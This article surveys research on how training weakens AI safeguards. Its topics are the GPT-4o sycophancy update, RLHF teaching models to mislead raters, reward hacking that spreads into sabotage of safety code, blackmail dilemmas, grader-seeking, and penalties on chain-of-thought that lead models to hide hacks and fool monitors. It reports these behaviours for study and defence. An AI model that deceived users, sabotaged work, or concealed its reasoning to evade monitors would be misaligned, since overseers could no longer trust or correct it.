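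TAR's creators claimed that it resisted fine-tuning for thousands of steps, but Qi and colleagues removed most of the protection with 1,000 steps of the same kind of training. The attacker needed only a few more runs or a better choice of settings. The claim covered only fine-tuning, so abliteration doesn't contradict it, but resistance to fine-tuning alone is of limited use if an easier method also works.

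Deeb and Roger's result contradicts the claim that current unlearning methods remove most of the knowledge. It is compatible with the weaker claim that these methods make the knowledge harder to reach, which could still help against someone who only asks the model questions.

Filtering has the best evidence of making attacks more expensive, though computing power is a small part of the expense. Each full attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be obtaining good training data. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble good data. They haven't measured how much worse an attack would be with cheaper data, so this estimate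 is much less certain than the number of steps.

Only one attacker has to pay this cost if the retrained copy is then shared, as abliterated models already are.

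## Training rewards that weakened the developer's own safeguards

A developer's own training can find a gap in a safeguard, much as a persistent user can. The developer may miss the gap if its tests have the same flaws as the reward.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI treated this as a possible safety problem because it could harm users' mental health or lead them to rely too heavily on the model emotionally.

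The update combined changes to the use of customer feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A made-up example shows how a new reward can undo a safeguard that nobody has touched. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering answer 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. The total depends on how much weight the developer gives to the ratings:

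| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Raising the other signal's weight shifts training from favoring honesty to favoring flattery, although the main signal scores the honest answer higher at either weight.

OpenAI's prepared tests of the update generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data behind the new reward, so this one probably shared the reward's bias toward agreeable answers. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty, even though its staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and released it.

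In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when user trials look good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight and release some updates to volunteers first. These promises concern testing and communication and do not limit how much weight training can give to users' ratings.

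The safeguard weakened in this case, because the model's behavior changed. OpenAI's account does not show by how much, since it gives no rate of sycophancy before or after the update. OpenAI also did not report removing the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the users' ratings contributed.

### When raters become easier to persuade

Raters can also reward a wrong answer because they don't notice the error. Gao and colleagues could not study this in their overoptimization experiments because they used a model in place of human judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward that imitates people's ratings.

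The researchers trained two models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. They recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge the answers, without telling them which came from the trained versions. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers had ten.

For the reading task, the researchers tried a general reward based on public comparisons of chatbots and a specific one based on people's judgments of similar arguments. This table shows how the human judgments changed after training:

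| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three experiments. For the last column, Wen and colleagues counted only questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so the increase can't come from one version making more errors than the other.

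In the programming experiment, the reward gave full credit to a program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. After training, the model's incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's incorrect programs typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests. On the reading task, the trained model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

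The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The programming result is the least certain because only ten people took part.

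Training made human approval a worse measure of these models' accuracy, though it did not make the models less accurate. People accepted many more wrong answers after the training, which weakens a safeguard if a company relies on them to catch a model's errors. An automatic detector based on a model's internal activity did not make up for the loss. It had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF.

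More time or better tools might have helped the evaluators. Today's models are far more capable than the ones in the study, but it isn't clear whether that eases or worsens the problem, since a stronger model may make fewer mistakes but produce more convincing arguments for the ones it does make.

### Cheating that spread to other behavior

A reward can also go wrong when no person judges the answers. Anthropic's *From Shortcuts to Sabotage* (November 2025) examined a model that learned to cheat on automatically graded programming tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the pretrained model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

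The model learned to cheat, as expected. According to Anthropic's summary, quoted in *When 'Successful' Safety Evaluations Become the Trap*, its scores rose sharply at the same point in training on every test of misalignment (behavior that goes against its developer's intentions). Nobody had trained it to misbehave in those other ways. In one test, the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, and it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

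Anthropic then applied ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. The model behaved well on chat-like tests but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent, so a developer that tested only conversations would have overestimated how well the training had worked.

Three remedies worked. Anthropic could stop the model from cheating, use more varied safety training, or tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The last method, called inoculation prompting, reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. The misalignment apparently came less from the cheating itself than from learning to cheat against instructions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call inoculation prompting a partial remedy and cite later work in which it still had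 undesirable effects.

The experiment shows that cheating can spread into other behavior, but not how often this happens in normal training. The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied information about cheating, which made the outcome more likely.

A follow-up found a much narrower effect. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated on benchmarks but did no worse than the regular Opus on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But Anthropic could get it to comply with such requests by adding that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

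It isn't clear why the damage spread so much less this time. Astral Codex Ten tentatively suggests that the model may have treated cheating a grader as part of passing its training, and not as a guide to how it should behave elsewhere. That would resemble the effect of inoculation prompting. A safety test with no sign of a grader would have missed the problem.

### Models that side with their grader

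Hacker Opus raises the question of how much a model's good behavior depends on what it expects a grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research call this dependence reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that does what its developer wants and a model that does what its grader rewards act identically whenever the developer and the grader agree.

A model can respond to a grader without writing about it, so reading the chain of thought is not enough. A monitor of internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was tracking a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. Describing the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either, because a capable model may disbelieve the description or recognize a test.

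Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model had learned about its grader:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards one behavior and another authority wants the opposite. The other authority might be users or OpenAI's leadership.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
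3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behavior.

The measure is a simple difference:

Grader gap = rate of a behavior when the grader rewards it − rate when the grader rewards the opposite

The two authorities' preferences must conflict. In early trials, the researchers described only one authority's preference, and models inferred that other authorities wanted the same thing. A model might then adopt the grader's preferred style to please the user.

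The researchers applied the method to several saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They began with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other.

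They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it could complete its task only by using the tool. This table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the ones about a grader that rewards finishing the task changed little. The ones about a grader that rewards honesty made the model far more honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion article, reports the same pattern on a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

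Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose preferences they already knew. On one set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whether a model had learned to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. Training another model to reward hack increased its grader gap from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The experiment shows how a measurement can lose its value, but not that reinforcement learning weakens a trained safeguard, because the o3 checkpoints had received no safety training. In a test that the late checkpoint expected to reward honesty, it would keep its promise about 91% of the time and look fairly safe. That score would be of little use for predicting its behavior once it expected a different reward. More safety training might not solve this, because the model could learn which situations reward honesty without becoming more honest in general.

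The trend may not hold for all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, in which the effect did not appear. This was one person's course project on a different model with different training, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a good reason not to assume that every run of reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

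### Why a trait can spread without anyone rewarding it

Nobody at OpenAI set out to reward flattery, and Anthropic's graders did not pay for sabotage. A trait can still become more common if it tends to appear in the responses that score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average value of a trait:

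Change in average trait = Cov(ω, z)

Here z is the trait's value, such as 1 for a flattering response and 0 for any other. A training step multiplies each response's probability by ω, which averages 1. The covariance, Cov, is positive if responses with the trait gain more probability than the rest.

Suppose 20% of a model's responses are flattering, and a training step multiplies the probability of each flattering response by 1.2 and of every other response by 0.95. The flattering share rises to 0.20 × 1.2, or 24%. This increase of four percentage points equals the covariance between flattery and the multiplier, 0.04. If each later step raises the odds of flattery by the same factor, the share reaches about 72% after ten steps. The calculation is the same whether the reward is for flattery itself or for something that flattering responses happen to have, such as confidence.

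Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can measure and compare explanations they have mostly argued about in words. Van der Weij and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning.

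The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. If training covers 100 kinds of task equally, a trick that works on only one kind helps in 1% of the training, but working out what the grader rewards can help in all of it. Adding more kinds of task makes the narrow trick less useful without weakening the general strategy.

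*Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the training is varied enough. For real systems, this is a hypothesis, and the Olmo 3 result suggests that other conditions matter too.

The prediction and Anthropic's finding that more varied safety training reduced misalignment can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Varied training favors any general trait that goes with high reward, and that trait could be honesty if every grader reliably rewarded it. Following the grader earns more reward than honesty only where graders make mistakes, such as giving full marks to a program that cheats.

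A trait can spread without affecting the reward, so a developer may not see it in the training scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* therefore recommends monitoring traits throughout training even when the reward does not target them. For the GPT-4o update, that would have meant measuring flattery as well as users' approval.

### Training on the test

A developer that measures a bad trait may be tempted to train against the measurement. Anthropic tried this after its Claude 4 models did badly on tests of agentic misalignment. These tests place a model in a fictional dilemma where, for example, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training against the measurement with broader training.

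Their main explanation for the failures is that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no examples of the model using tools as an agent. In dilemmas that this training did not cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AIs. On that account, the safeguard had never covered agents, and the new tests exposed this gap rather than any erosion caused by reinforcement learning.

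The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. The misalignment rate below is an average over three tests, which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in dilemmas like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
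| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Examples of good behavior helped surprisingly little, despite closely resembling the test. Adding the reasons for that behavior helped much more. In another set of examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. These examples were less like the test, but they did as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas with about 1/28 as much text.

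The quality of the examples mattered as well as their subject. As the last step in producing the advice examples, Anthropic had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

The low scores from test-like training were misleading, because that training did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did better on an older version of Anthropic's audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, showed the same problem. It had been trained on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

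Training on the test therefore damaged the measurement more than it improved the safeguard. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. They still consider training on the test sensible for a narrow problem, such as a single jailbreak, where the test covers most of what the developer wants to fix.

Training on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, also reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding tools to ordinary safety exercises reduced agentic misalignment too, even though the model did not need the tools. These experiments used Anthropic's own models and tests, and they did not end the problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and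 assisting fraud.

OpenAI found similar benefits from broad training when it added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being to its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks, and harmful fine-tuning eroded the new traits less easily, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*.

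Teaching a model the reasons for its values before training it on examples also helped in a study led by Chloe Li. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those* reports that this method cut agentic misalignment from 54% to 7% in one open model and from 68% to 5% in another. Li and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's experiments, the gains from documents and stories lasted through reinforcement learning, and alignment kept improving during it.

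## What happened when training penalized a model's written reasoning

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can become less informative when the model is trained against it, just as a test can when a model is trained on it. If training penalizes the signs of cheating that the monitor looks for, the model may keep cheating but stop mentioning it.

### Why developers read the reasoning

Judging an agent by its results alone is slow, because a person may have to read thousands of lines of code to find one trick. The agent sometimes states the trick in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended investing in such monitoring, but warned that it may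 be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying two rates:

Monitorability = share of misbehavior flagged × share of good behavior left alone

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and so does one that flags nothing.

A good score doesn't mean the reasoning is complete. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text gives a full and accurate picture of how it reached an answer. It makes a weaker claim about its own Claude Mythos Preview, which is that the model probably can't use information in long, step-by-step work if the text leaves that information out. On this view, monitoring is most reliable when the misbehavior is difficult enough to require written reasoning.

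### Why a penalty can change only the words

Suppose a programming task gives a model a reward of 1 for passing its automatic tests. Honest work passes 40% of the time, and a reward hack passes 90%. The developer subtracts 0.6 from the reward whenever the model's reasoning mentions a hack.

| Behavior | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 | 0.4 |
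| Hack that the reasoning mentions | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Hack that the reasoning does not mention | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the penalty, honest work earns more reward than an openly described hack, as the developer intended. But a hack the model doesn't mention earns the most, and a larger penalty would not change that. The penalty works only if the model has to write about a hack to carry it out well. For example, if unmentioned hacks passed the tests only 30% of the time, honest work would earn the most reward.

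OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalizing a model for expressing an intent to misbehave in its written reasoning did not stop most of the misbehavior and led the model to hide its intent.

### Google's accidental experiment

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small training run, outside any production model, that accidentally applied a penalty for hacking to the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related wording fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the amount of hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant.

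The effect on someone who reads only the reasoning is easiest to see with 100 hacks. The last column assumes that the number of hacks grew by the same 26% as the signs of hacking:

| | Before | After, same number of hacks | After, 26% more hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 64 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 36 | 46 |

If the model hacked as often as before, someone reading its reasoning would count 64 hacks instead of 89 and conclude that hacking had fallen by 28%. If it hacked 26% more often, the reader would count 80 and still think hacking had fallen by about 10%. A developer who tracked only the wording might report a 61% improvement. Wording about hacking probably fell more than the number of mentioned hacks because a word count can include hacks that the model considered but did not carry out.

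Nearly two thirds of the hacks were still mentioned in the reasoning after the penalty, so a developer who only wants to know whether a model hacks at all would soon find out. If each hack is mentioned or not independently of the others, the chance that three in a row go unmentioned rises from about 0.1% to about 5%. The loss is more serious for a monitor that has to stop every harmful action, because it would miss about three times as many as before. If the monitor flagged exactly the hacks mentioned in the reasoning and wrongly flagged 5% of honest solutions, its score on OpenAI's measure would fall from 0.84 to 0.60.

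This was one run, so the effect could be much larger or smaller with another model, penalty or set of tasks. The comparison run is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in wording. The 26% rise in hacking is harder to attribute to the penalty, because reinforcement learning can make hacking more common even without one.

### Anthropic's accidental exposures

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a training task). The error affected graphical interface tasks, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

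Google's penalty targeted hacking, whereas Anthropic's error meant the reasoning could affect the reward through anything the reward code measured. In some cases that code used a preference model, which might give higher scores to reasoning that looks agreeable. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers some effect plausible.

Anthropic's test results were mixed. In SHADE-Arena, a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When models wrote long chains of thought, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. On a second test of this kind, Mythos Preview did about as well as Claude Opus. It was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret through a long conversation. Replacing its reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not hurt its answers, which suggests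 that the text meant what it appeared to mean. The comparisons with Opus 4.6 cannot isolate the effect of the error, because Opus 4.6 was trained with the same error.

The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research criticized Anthropic's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It pointed out that a separate error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning, in fewer than 0.01% of samples near the end of training. An older model's reasoning, that of Claude Opus 4, was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.

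Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, a sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one. The same sample would have less than a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. An automated check might do better by changing only the reasoning in a finished episode and testing whether the reward changes. Redwood thinks building a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks, though it describes its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic as speculation.

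Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models write out considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that training pressure is largely responsible, but he doubts that these accidents were the main source of that pressure. He thinks it more likely that the models do some reasoning in their ordinary answers, which training does reward, and that the effects carry over to the chain of thought. Examples written by earlier models, which Anthropic uses to start training new ones, could pass on the same habits. Anthropic names both routes as possible influences on Mythos Preview.

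OpenAI has also accidentally let graders see some models' reasoning. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood largely accepts that the effect on those models was small, but explains how an overall score could miss serious damage. Suppose a model's reasoning mentions a dangerous goal in one of every 1,000 episodes, and the grader penalizes only those episodes. Training could eliminate the mentions without changing the model's average monitorability. Developers would then lose rare and valuable evidence that something was wrong. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had suppressed this kind of evidence.

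### Other reasons for less readable reasoning

Monitorability can also decline when nobody has penalized the reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examined four influences at OpenAI: pretraining, model architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models. They measured two abilities that could make monitoring harder: solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning contains.

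Pretraining affects the first ability. Developers measure its progress by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text:

Perplexity = exp(average of −log P(next token))

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity did better without written reasoning. This is awkward for developers because pretraining is meant to lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) reports the same strong correlation and asks all leading developers to publish theirs.

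Some architectural changes also improved models' performance without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase models' control over their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale the models up. Their two measures are imperfect, as they acknowledge, because models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some tests, according to Inc. Russia.

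GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is to identify why a particular model became harder to monitor. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessors. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points to a recent architecture change that lets OpenAI's models compute for longer before writing each token, which may leave less written reasoning for a monitor to read. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI denies that either the architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Outsiders can't easily check this, since OpenAI has the training records and the earlier versions of the model.

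OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, despite the decline, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI bases its concern mostly on tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. The trend has continued, with GPT-6.2 Astra evading monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

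Penalties that do not target the reasoning can still affect it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in simple environments that penalized models only for the content of their final answers. When the penalty discouraged answers that mentioned a certain kind of cheating, the reasoning stopped mentioning it as well. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a KL penalty, which only discourages a model from moving far from its starting point, had a similar result. The models learned to hack, but their reasoning did not reflect it.

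A developer who finds that a model's reasoning has become less informative therefore can't assume that a penalty on the reasoning caused this. To show that it did, the developer needs to compare two similar runs that differ in the penalty, as Google did.

### Keeping penalties off the reasoning

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have mainly responded by avoiding training against what a model writes in its chain of thought. In 2025, OpenAI recommended that developers not apply strong optimization pressure to the chain of thought. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's safety report on that model says the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Anthropic has the same policy, and the only exceptions it lists for Mythos Preview are the technical error and some training examples selected with filters that could read the reasoning.

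An Anthropic experiment indicates what a developer could lose by abandoning the policy. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite records of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably caught, to make them harder to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still rated every hack as a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40% of the hacks rated below severe. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train models against this monitor. That objection applies only while Anthropic follows the policy, and the 8% error shows that a developer can break such a policy without noticing.

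The policy's most direct drawback is that a developer who finds evidence of hacking in a model's reasoning can't penalize that reasoning, even though OpenAI says such training may improve performance in the short run. The developer instead has to find and fix the cause, such as a faulty test that rewards cheating. This can be slow when the cause is unclear, and Anthropic says its remedies for blackmail took several months to develop. In the meantime, reward hacking can spread to other behavior.

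Unrestricted reasoning can also contain material a company doesn't want its customers to see. OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarize or clean up the text, which keeps the original available for monitoring but adds another system to run.

According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found earlier that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, which is expensive for a company that answers millions of requests.

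Not penalizing a model's written reasoning may not be enough to keep it monitorable, since pretraining and rewards for final answers also affect it. Redwood Research warns companies and activists against focusing too much on this one precaution. OpenAI now tests monitorability during training and again before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), so it can detect a decline from any cause.

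Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose training the reasoning directly, but with a reward for being informative instead of a penalty for what it admits. Their reward uses mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the model's output:

Mutual information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning

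If a model's answers are equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the uncertainty is one bit. Reasoning that lets a reader correctly predict whether an answer will be safe 90% of the time removes about half a bit, and reasoning unrelated to the answer removes none. The method doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't reward the model for evading one.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues tested a reward for monitorability on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, in one case by training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three, but the reward is still a proxy, and a production run would apply far more optimization pressure to it than a small experiment does.
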